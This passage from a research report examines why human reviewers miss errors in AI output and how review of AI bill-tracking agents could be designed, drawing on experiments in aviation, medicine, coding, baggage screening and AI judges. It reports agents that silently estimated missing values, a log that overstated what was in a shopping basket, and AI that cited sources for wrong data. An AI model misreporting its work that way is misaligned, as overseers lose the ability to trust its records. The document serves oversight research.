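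The researchers will also examine Claude's output from before the human check, mainly to see whether Claude can find its own errors. However, the planned analysis will miss most of the errors that the verifier corrects. Suppose Claude records 48 participants, the verifier corrects it to 84, and the human pair also has 84. The pairs now agree, so the adjudicator won't judge that entry. The errors that the adjudicator does judge will mostly be those the verifier missed. The team could fix this by comparing Claude's raw output with the verified table for every entry, since it will have both. The protocol does not list time among its outcomes.

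Deliberately adding errors to the data would measure the detection rate more directly. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) reports a test of this kind, in which an AI checked a table that people had made and the researchers had altered. The AI noticed one of ten wrong publication dates and one of four passages of random text. It missed all 40 cells that were wrong because of swapped columns or rows, and cited page numbers to support them. None of the trials above gave human verifiers a table with deliberately added errors, so the verifiers' detection rates remain unknown.

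### From trial reports to bills

In Gartlehner and colleagues' trial, the review teams had already chosen the studies before extraction began, so no document could be missed. A tracker has to find its documents first, and AI is less reliable at this. TrialMind's searches found 78% of the studies that 100 published reviews had included. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) describes a model trained to pick out relevant studies for one review. If it had screened the studies before people saw them, it would have removed 86% of the irrelevant ones but also 8.82% of the relevant ones.

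If both rates applied to one pipeline, the verifier would see about 71% of the relevant documents. With the 89.4% recall of Gartlehner's AI-assisted team, the finished table would contain about 64% of the relevant facts. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from different tasks, but it shows that the 91% accuracy is a poor guide to how a whole pipeline performs. Even the 78% covers only studies that the original reviewers had found.

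The documents in these trials also do not change, whereas Colorado's bill 25B-004 went through ten versions. At five minutes per version, verifying that bill would take 50 minutes.

Rerunning the agent can also introduce errors even when the document has not changed. Gartlehner's group gave Claude 2 the same ten articles and prompts twice, four weeks apart. It made about as many errors each time, but all except one were in different places. A tracker that rebuilds the whole record at every update could therefore replace an approved date with a wrong one. It would be safer to keep approved fields as they are unless the official text behind them changes, and to send any other difference back to the reviewer.

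Published articles may also be easier for the AI than new bills, which cannot be in its training data. Gartlehner warns that a model may have partly memorised the test articles during training, which would inflate its score.

When the right document is already in hand and the fields are clearly defined, an AI with a human verifier can produce a record about as accurate as two people would, in roughly two-thirds of the time. This is the finding most likely to carry over to routine monitoring, but it assumes that the verifier spends minutes on each document, as the reviewers in these trials did, and stays as careful through months of mostly correct records, which none of the trials tested.

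## Experiments on why reviewers miss errors

Research on why people overlook a machine's mistakes began in aviation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine did not flag. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an early experiment on it in 1999, in which students used a basic flight simulator.

### A cockpit aid that sometimes failed

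*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched four gauges and a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, they had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button. Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

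Students with the aid missed 41% of the six events it did not announce, compared with 3% for students without the aid. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges or the map contradicted it. Only one student followed none of the six wrong instructions.

On average, the students guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They underestimated the aid and still didn't watch the gauges closely enough to catch the events it missed, so blind faith in it doesn't explain their errors. A warning that "AI can make mistakes" may therefore do little for a reviewer who already believes that it can.

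The students also did better overall with the aid, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 without it. Skitka's averages imply that the aid added about 13 correct responses for every 100 events where it worked and removed about 52 for every 100 where it failed. At those rates, it would have stopped being useful if it had failed at about a fifth of events. This estimate is rough, partly because students would probably trust such a bad aid less, and partly because pressing any button, even the wrong one, counted as noticing an unannounced event.

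Experienced pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which nearly every pilot shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Afterwards, the same pilots said in a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough reason to shut the engine down.

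A wrong instruction in the simulator is like a wrong date in a bill record that links to the official text, because in both cases the person checking can look up the correct information. The comparison is weaker for the unannounced events, because the students could see every gauge, while a final reviewer cannot see a bill that the pipeline never fetched.

### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, diagnosed six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. These doctors gave the right main diagnosis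 in 76% of cases, compared with 91% for the others. If the errors lowered accuracy only in the three altered cases, the doctors were right in about 62% of those.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show how much harm the wrong advice did. If doctors would have got 62% of those cases right on their own, the wrong advice didn't lower their accuracy. Some of the gap between the groups is due to the benefit of good advice.

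An experiment with mammograms has the same gap in its design, but the effect was so large that it is hard to doubt that wrong suggestions did harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly. If the wrong suggestions had done no harm, the inexperienced radiologists would have rated only a fifth of those mammograms correctly unaided, which is implausible.

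Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, avoided the problem by recording each doctor's own answer first. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After each answer, they saw a response from an AI system called CORA, along with its sources. They judged whether the sources supported the response and could change their own answer.

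With help from the AI, CORA, the doctors' accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. Of the 46 doctors, 37 improved and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. In the 48 cases where the doctor was right at first and CORA was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 31 times (65%).

In those 48 decisions, doctors kept their own right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they judged that none of the sources supported CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one source did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random. A doctor who already finds an answer persuasive may also judge its sources more generously, so the sources may not have caused all of the difference.

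Still, this result is worrying for bill tracking, where the usual safeguard is a link to the source. If the link beside the outdated summary of Colorado's 25B-004 led to the introduced version of the bill, a reviewer who clicked it would find matching text, and the summary would look well supported.

These doctors also had the advantage of committing to an answer before they saw the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI security auditors, lists this among the measures that reduce over-reliance. Most reviewers of bill records lack this advantage, and a reviewer who opens a form that the agent has already filled in has no earlier answer to defend.

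People do better when a cue shows them where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained to use AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three pieces of the advice were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the scores of three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both cues together, so the benefit could have come from either.

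Trials that planted no errors found more mixed effects of AI help. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark of medical second opinions, summarises three of them. In the first, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses. In the second, it improved their decisions about patient care but made them slower. In the third, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Final review is meant to improve on the AI's own output, but neither the second nor the third trial showed that doctors with AI reliably did better than the AI alone.

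### Confident approval of silent defects

It is easier to tell whether a reviewer was right when the work is software, because researchers can test whether a program meets its requirements. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each and a coding agent whose first attempt the researchers controlled. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two it was wrong and failed an automatic check, with a comment that explained the problem. In the last two it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the check. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

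Participants readily found the defects that the check exposed, but fixed only 28 of the 71 (39%) that it did not expose. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they failed as when they succeeded, so a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether a record is right.

Few of the failures came from doing nothing. The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent defect:

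| Stage reached | Silent defects, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more without following this route. The largest loss is between the first and second rows, where people checked the code but tested the wrong thing. In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases the participant produced a result that revealed the error but did not understand what it meant.

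Some participants checked the code well. One noticed that the supplied example never tested a requirement to treat capital and small letters alike, tried it, and saw the code fail. The equivalent for a bill record is to open the final act and look for the start date. Confirming that the link works and the title matches is like rerunning the supplied example. Software that logged every click would record extra checking in 92% of the cases here, including most of the failures.

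Programming skill mattered more than practice with AI agents. The six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, though both groups were small. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than people who rarely did. If the same holds for legislation, an organisation should choose reviewers for their knowledge of the law rather than their experience with AI agents.

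The study is an imperfect guide to routine monitoring. The tasks were short, and participants had some reason to treat them as unimportant. One said they "felt low stakes". Participants received defective code in four of the six tasks, a far higher share than someone reviewing a good agent would see.

### When errors are rare

Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated the prevalence effect in 2005 with a simplified version of airport baggage screening, in which people searched cluttered images for tools. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom found a tool stopped searching each image sooner.

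If bill reviewers are affected to the same degree, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors when they are common would catch about 60% when only 1% of items are wrong. At five minutes per item and $60 an hour, each caught error would cost about $833, compared with $625 if the reviewer still caught 80%.

Anyone who looks long enough at an image of a suitcase can see a tool in it, but a reviewer can't spot a wrong date in a bill record without opening the official text. Rarity could therefore reduce detection more for bill records than for images, because a reviewer who has opened 200 sources and found no errors may stop opening them, and would then catch almost no wrong dates. The reduction could also be smaller than for images if the reviewer follows a checklist that requires opening the source every time.

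The experiments with AI output provide little evidence about which is more likely, because so much of the output was wrong. Half of the recommendations were wrong for the doctors in Pakistan who received planted errors, and 30% of the suggestions were wrong in the later part of the mammogram experiment. Chanda and colleagues came closest to realistic conditions, with CORA wrong in 92 of 736 decisions, or one in eight. Reviewing time is an obvious obstacle to testing lower error rates. To show a reviewer 50 errors at a rate of 1%, researchers would need 5,000 items, which would take about 417 hours to review at five minutes each.

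Skitka's simulator is the nearest substitute, since its aid failed to announce only six of 100 events. Both groups of students faced the same events at the same rate, but only one group had the aid. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people rely on a mostly accurate aid. It did not vary how often the aid failed, so it cannot show whether the students would have missed a larger share of the unannounced events if the aid had failed less often.

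The coding study hints that one correct task may be enough to undo the caution people develop after a failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the check had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and only six people contributed to the second figure.

### Less effort with a better AI

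A reviewer may also reasonably decide to check less. Dell'Acqua models this choice in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In the model, a recruiter receives an AI's opinion of a job candidate and can either follow it or study the application carefully. Careful study always gives the right answer but takes effort, so the recruiter does it only when the AI's opinion leaves enough doubt to justify that effort.

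A simplified version of Dell'Acqua's model shows why a better AI can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to the recruiter and the effort of careful study subtracts 0.1. If the AI is right 85% of the time, studying an application raises the chance of a correct decision by 0.15, which is worth the effort, so the recruiter studies every application and makes no mistakes. If the AI is right 95% of the time, studying raises that chance by only 0.05, so the recruiter follows the AI and is wrong 5% of the time. In the full model, the AI's confidence varies between candidates, so recruiters stop checking gradually as the AI improves.

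Dell'Acqua acknowledges that assuming careful study never fails exaggerates the problem. If a careful reviewer catches 80% of errors, an AI that is right 85% of the time leads to a final accuracy of 97%. Without checking, an AI that is right 95% of the time gives a worse result, but one that is right 98% of the time gives a better one. So a better agent can lower the quality of the published records until it becomes accurate enough to make up for the lost checking.

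Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each assessed 44 job applications in a paid hour. They had to pick candidates with strong mathematical ability. The applications came from an international skills survey, so the right answers were known. Recruiters were randomly assigned an AI that was right 100%, about 85% or about 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. Recruiters first practised on 12 applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI's help. The other 32 counted, and recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

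Recruiters with the 75% AI judged applications more accurately than those with the 85% AI, spent longer on each one and were less likely to follow the AI automatically. The effect came from the more experienced recruiters. They could improve on the weaker AI's advice, but when the AI was very good they did worse than inexperienced colleagues because they wrongly overruled it.

This is good evidence that an AI's quality changes how hard people work, because the recruiters were randomly assigned their AIs. The size of the effect could be quite different in bill tracking. Even a diligent recruiter often has to guess an applicant's mathematical ability from an application, whereas the official text usually settles a bill's start date. Bill reviewers also seldom know how accurate their agent is and have to infer it from the errors they notice. A careless reviewer notices few, so the agent will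 seem better than it is and the reviewer will have even less reason to check.

The pipeline would probably omit more with a worse agent, and reviewers can't see those omissions however hard they work, so none of this is a reason to buy one.

### Fatigue and time pressure

People often assert that reviewers get worse over a long session. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that repeated permission requests cause "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve, and that long use of automation erodes the skills a supervisor needs. Their position paper draws on earlier automation research and developers' own accounts, but does not report an experiment that measured error detection at the start and end of a session.

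In the coding study, detection improved between the two halves of the session. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three. They were just as likely to do some extra checking in both halves, but recognised more of the defects in the second. Between the halves, they saw how their first three solutions had performed, and one participant recalled being surprised by a failure and checking more thoroughly afterwards. This feedback, along with practice, may have outweighed any tiredness. Six short tasks are also very different from a day of approvals, so the result does not show that fatigue is harmless.

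A monitoring team could run a more direct test by planting errors of equal difficulty in the first and last hours of a shift. With 50 errors in each hour, a fall in the detection rate from 80% to 60% would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. A fall to 70% would not, so the team would have to combine results from many shifts. The team would also need to vary the order of the planted errors between reviewers, in case the later ones happened to be harder.

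Similarly, the evidence doesn't establish that time pressure makes reviewers miss more errors. In the coding study, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. This difference doesn't show that more time improves detection, because participants who found the defect also spent time fixing it. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, people said they checked less when they were in a hurry. That is believable, but the interviews didn't measure how many errors they missed.

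To separate cause from effect, an experiment would have to assign reviewers different time limits at random. None of the experiments above did so.

### Reviewers who overrule the AI

Human oversight can fail for reasons other than too much trust. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested oversight with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a conference paper, describes the experiment. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) gives a longer account.

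Each professional made 12 choices, each between two applicants for a job or loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of AI they had, and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

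People did not follow the advice very closely, and the warning made no difference. Even when the AI's overall grade clearly favoured one applicant, professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

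The grades still influenced decisions. Professionals without AI tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

EU Policy Lab (2024), the team within the Commission's Joint Research Centre that ran the project, wrote that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". A year later, EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an unfair AI as a fair one. Both statements are accurate, but only the second explains why the oversight failed. A check lowers the share of errors only if reviewers reject wrong output more often than correct output. A reviewer who rejects 45% of correct records and 45% of wrong ones intervenes often, but the share of wrong records among those approved is the same as before the review.

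The experiment applies only partly to bill tracking. Choosing an applicant involves personal preferences, and the professionals had no source that would settle who was better. A bill's status leaves much less room for preference than the questions of whether the bill is relevant or whether the organisation should oppose it. On those two questions, a reviewer may overrule a good agent as readily as a bad one.

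### Why no single number marks the point of failure

The experiments don't establish a number of consecutive approvals, or a level of agent accuracy, at which review stops working. For each experiment, the table gives the share of AI outputs that were wrong and how often people got the answer right despite a wrong output.

| Experiment | AI outputs that were wrong | People right despite the AI's failure |
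|---|---|---|
| Skitka, aid silent | 6% | 59% |
| Skitka, wrong instruction | 6% | 35% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 65% of those who were right at first |
| Mammograms | 30% of the last 40 | 20% to 46%, depending on experience |
| Doctors in Pakistan | 50% | About 62%, if clean cases were unaffected |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 67%, half of them flagged by the check | 39% of silent defects |

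The percentages in the last column do not rise or fall steadily with the error rate, so an organisation can learn little from an agent's accuracy about how well people will check it. This doesn't refute the prevalence effect, because the experiments differ in almost every other way, and "right" means something different in each row.

Participants in the coding study fixed the silent defect 75% of the time in the easiest task and 8% of the time in the hardest. The researchers had not noticed in their pilot that the tasks would differ so much. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its records wrong and the reviewer catches 8% of those errors, as in the hardest task. The reviewer would approve about 99.2% of the records. The approval rate would be about the same if the agent got 1% wrong and the reviewer caught 75% of the errors, as in the easiest task. An alarm set at a 99% approval rate would go off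 in both cases, although 9.3% of the approved records would be wrong in the first and only about 0.25% in the second.

A limit on consecutive approvals has the same weakness. The second agent would fairly often produce 100 correct records in a row, and a reviewer would be right to approve them all. A run of 100 approvals for the first agent would almost always include several mistakes.

People also give up on checking sooner when it takes more effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that an AI's explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out from scratch. In other settings, explanations can increase over-reliance.

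In Dell'Acqua's model, the accuracy at which a person stops checking depends on how much effort a check takes, so it may differ between parts of a single bill record. Confirming a bill's status on the legislature's website takes a few seconds, so a reviewer might keep doing it for an agent that is right 99% of the time. Checking a summary means reading the act and perhaps the law it amends, and the same reviewer might stop doing that when the agent is right only 90% of the time. An organisation that measured one detection rate for the whole record would average the two and could miss that nobody was checking the summaries.

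## Experiments on better ways to arrange the review

In Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an AI agent uses a web browser while a person watches, approves its plan and can take over. The program keeps a log of every step, with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people find errors using this log, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

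### Three studies of one agent's log

In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Participants working with the agent completed this task 12 times and got it wrong 10 times. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants noticed.

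The simplest task, ordering a pizza, went wrong once in nine attempts. The log listed three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser held only two.

The second study tested three ways of summarizing the log. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text had citations linking its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were right.

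| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The ranking is plausible because participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except steps. But each summary had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. The percentages for wrong answers are also based on only 23 judgements each (9, 12 and 15 correct), so chance could explain the gap.

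For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the log, with links, highlights and a green tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary log, and the tasks were balanced this time. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the ordinary log, a difference of two judgements out of 48.

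The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. The new display's gain of two came entirely from right answers, of which participants rejected two with the old display and none with the new one.

When participants caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old, though the difference could be due to chance. When they missed one, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks raised confidence. The researchers had prepared the specification by hand from the agent's log, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met still got a tick.

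For a bill record, a list of assumptions could include "summary based on the introduced version" or "effective date taken as the date of signature". Either one could have prompted a reviewer to recheck the record for Colorado's 25B-004. A green tick beside "summary matches the bill" would only repeat the agent's assessment.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a larger, preregistered experiment, also found that a richer display did not help participants tell an AI's good advice from bad, though it changed how often they followed the advice. Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides rejected correct advice.

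### Linking each field to its source

Linking each field to its source passage saves the reviewer from searching for it. *From archive to resource* (2026) describes systems at the drug companies Bayer and Roche that return every value with the exact words it came from, the page number and the section name. This sped up checking and let reviewers tell whether the model had searched the wrong section or misread the right one, which are errors that need different fixes.

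It is less clear whether links help people catch errors. In *HoT* (2025), 63 students each judged ten AI answers to arithmetic and reading problems, drawn from a pool in which half the answers were wrong. Some students saw the supporting facts highlighted in both the question and the answer, while the others saw the same answers without highlights.

| | With highlights | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
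| Right answers accepted | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers caught | 55% | 72% |

The paper estimates that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because most AI answers are right. At these rates, highlights improve overall accuracy whenever fewer than about a quarter of the answers are wrong. But overall accuracy is a poor measure of a reviewer whose job is to catch errors. If 100 of 1,000 records were wrong, reviewers with highlights would accept about 51 more of the correct records but miss 45 errors instead of 28.

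A more basic problem with links to outside pages is that people seldom open them. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, cite an experiment in which people clicked on at least one source only 22% to 28% of the time. In their own experiment, 208 online workers decided whether to rely on an AI's verdicts about factual claims, with two source documents available in the same window. Participants named the documents as the most useful information, though they used them less when the AI also gave an explanation. Every participant had the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

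In a pilot for that experiment, participants who had unlimited time and had to decide whether a claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study reliance on AI, so they changed the question and added a time limit. An organisation that wants its reviewers to check the source could take the simpler approach of keeping the original question and setting no time limit.

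*TASCopilot* (2026), which describes a tool that extracts facts from physics papers, notes that locating a quotation confirms that the words are in the paper, but a person still has to judge whether they support the extracted value. With bills, the quotation may also come from a superseded version. Having the software open the newest version on the legislature's own list would be safer than letting the agent choose the link.

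### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

A reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the agent's can compare the two. According to *Is That Clear?* (2026), earlier experiments found that designs that make people deliberate can reduce over-reliance on AI, although people like them less. The dermatology doctors who used CORA answered before seeing the advice, but no group in that study saw the advice first, so we can't tell from it how much the order helped.

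*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) reverses the usual division of work. People extracted comparisons between methods from scientific papers, a language model checked each entry against the paper, and a person settled any disagreement. This order was meant to avoid automation bias, but using it for every field in a tracker would lose most of the time that automation was supposed to save.

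A tracker could instead reserve the method for one or two fields where an error is plausible and would be serious. The reviewer could open the official act, enter the start date and write one line on what the act changes before the form shows the agent's answers. For 25B-004, a reviewer writing that line from the text would have to notice that the only new words were dates. The organisation could also measure the agent's errors against this independent set of answers, which Consult's evaluators did not have when reviewers started from its ticked boxes.

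### Planting known errors

Airports have seeded errors into live work for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* describes threat image projection, which adds stored pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real luggage. The added pictures make targets less rare, give screeners feedback they would otherwise rarely get, and measure how many threats they catch. Clinical laboratories face a similar test, in which they must analyse real patients' samples alongside samples whose results the inspectors already know, or risk sanctions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that no AI company has published a comparable test of the people who review what its AI monitors flag.

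Seeding can measure detection with little disruption to ordinary work. For *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, researchers slipped known cancer cases into the routine workload of a practice with 14 radiologists. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing. The radiologists missed a larger share of cancers during routine work than in a laboratory session where cancers were common.

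Seeds may also make people better at finding real targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T that appeared in 10% of images. The researchers added 50 images to one block of 250 and gave students feedback after each added image. For about half of the students, all 50 contained a T and were scattered through the block. For the rest, only half of the 50 contained a T, and all 50 came together in the middle. Both groups found more of the real targets in that block, with almost no extra false alarms. On average, students also searched about 8% longer before reporting that an image had no T.

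The benefit depended on what the researchers planted. When students had to look for two different letters, they improved more at finding the one that appeared more often in the extra images. If the same is true of bill records, planting wrong dates will help reviewers find wrong dates but do little to help them catch summaries that describe old duties as new. Another experiment suggested that the benefit came from targets seeming more common, rather than from the feedback.

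Reviewing seeds takes time that could go to a second reader. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) compared seeding with a second reader at equal workload. In one condition, pairs of observers searched images, 4% of which contained a target, and a third person settled disagreements. In the other, one observer searched each image, and extra images with known targets raised the share containing a target to 44%. In the second experiment, which used shapes that resembled tumours, observers who saw the extra images found more targets but also raised more false alarms. Neither experiment gave convincing evidence that these observers were better at telling targets from harmless shapes, and Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

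Both experiments were small, with seven pairs of observers each, and their result matters less for bills than for mammograms. A false alarm in breast screening can send a healthy woman for more tests, while a reviewer who wrongly suspects a date loses a few minutes checking it against the act. Seeding could therefore be worthwhile for a tracker even if it only makes reviewers more suspicious.

### Two independent reviewers

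The evidence for a second reader is mixed. Chen and Howe cite a baggage-search experiment in which, when one person missed a target, the other usually missed it too. Becker and colleagues mention that result and a later one in which double reading reduced misses of rare targets.

In these experiments both readers saw the same images, but two reviewers of a bill record can start from different material. If the earlier account of shared mindsets is right, a second reviewer who starts from the official text, without seeing the agent's record or the first reviewer's decision, should make errors that are more independent of the first reviewer's. The experiments did not test this. Reviewing all 225 bills in the invented case a second time would take another 18.75 hours, so most organisations could do it only for the bills that matter most.

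### Sending only doubtful items to people

In selective review, the agent attaches a confidence score to each answer, and a person reviews only the answers that score below a cutoff. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. They used half of the cases to choose each system's cutoff and the other half to test it.

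Two of the systems, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate without help, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its answers to a person and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. The difference came from their confidence scores. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, Sonnet 5 would give the right one a higher score about 68% of the time and GPT-5.4 about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. An organisation that plans to review selectively should therefore test an agent's confidence scores as well as its accuracy.

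Chatrath and colleagues did not have clinicians review the referred answers, but assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right. To pass the test, GPT-5.4 needed reviewers to get 80.5% right and Sonnet 5 needed 68%, so GPT-5.4 would narrowly fail with reviewers who got 80% right. Real reviewers could well do worse on referred cases than on average ones, because the referred cases are likely to be the hardest.

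A reliability of 76% is also far too low for a record of legal duties. The published figures imply that about 16% of the answers Sonnet 5 did not send for review were wrong, as were about 22% of GPT-5.4's. When the target was 85%, every system had to send more than 90% of its answers to a person, which saved reviewers very little work. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values and could meet even the 76% target only by sending every answer for review.

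Another option is to select fields for human review by type. In *Who Fails Where?* (2026), a study of ultrasound reports, an AI extracted 97.3% of dates correctly but only 77.3% of categories. The paper recommends automatic rules for the reliable fields and compulsory human review for those that need interpretation. A bill's "effective date" would need human review even though it is a date, because someone has to decide which date counts.

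People should make that division themselves. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four older models which conditions in a rule a fixed check could settle and which needed judgement. Of 231 conditions from the EU's AI Act and American financial guidance, GPT-4o classified 41 as suitable for a fixed check, while Llama 3.1 classified 145 that way. On a set of operating rules for an AI agent, all four models tended to classify matters of judgement as mechanical, so a system that relied on them would never have sent those matters to a person. An AI produced the reference labels, so the exact error rates are uncertain, but the disagreement between the models does not depend on those labels. A tracker has few enough fields that a person can sort them once by hand.

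*Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) reports that 76% of an AI's checks on application forms needed no human intervention. That figure comes from examining the checks afterwards, so selective review could save that much work only if a system could identify the same 76% in advance.

Selective review can catch some omissions that ordinary final review would miss, because the agent can also send a person the bills that it rejected with low confidence. The reviewer still would not see bills that the keyword filter removed.

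### A second AI as the checker

An AI checker could compare every record with the official text at little cost. In *Metadata Extraction Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), a second model received each document along with the first model's answers, then produced its own. The second model's answers matched the correct values 80.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the first model's. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) tested different models on 100 errors planted in scientific papers. The models caught surprisingly different errors, so combining models helped.

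Planted errors are a generous test, though, because an agent's own errors are ones that a language model has already made. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes when they choose the better of two responses. Ten judges, built from five small open models, had an average correlation of 0.21 between their errors. The study converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

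judges ÷ (1 + (judges − 1) × correlation) = 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

More capable models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At the measured error correlation of 0.56, a second judge would repeat about 60% of the first one's mistakes, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent. A majority vote of the three was right 93.3% of the time, little better than a single judge.

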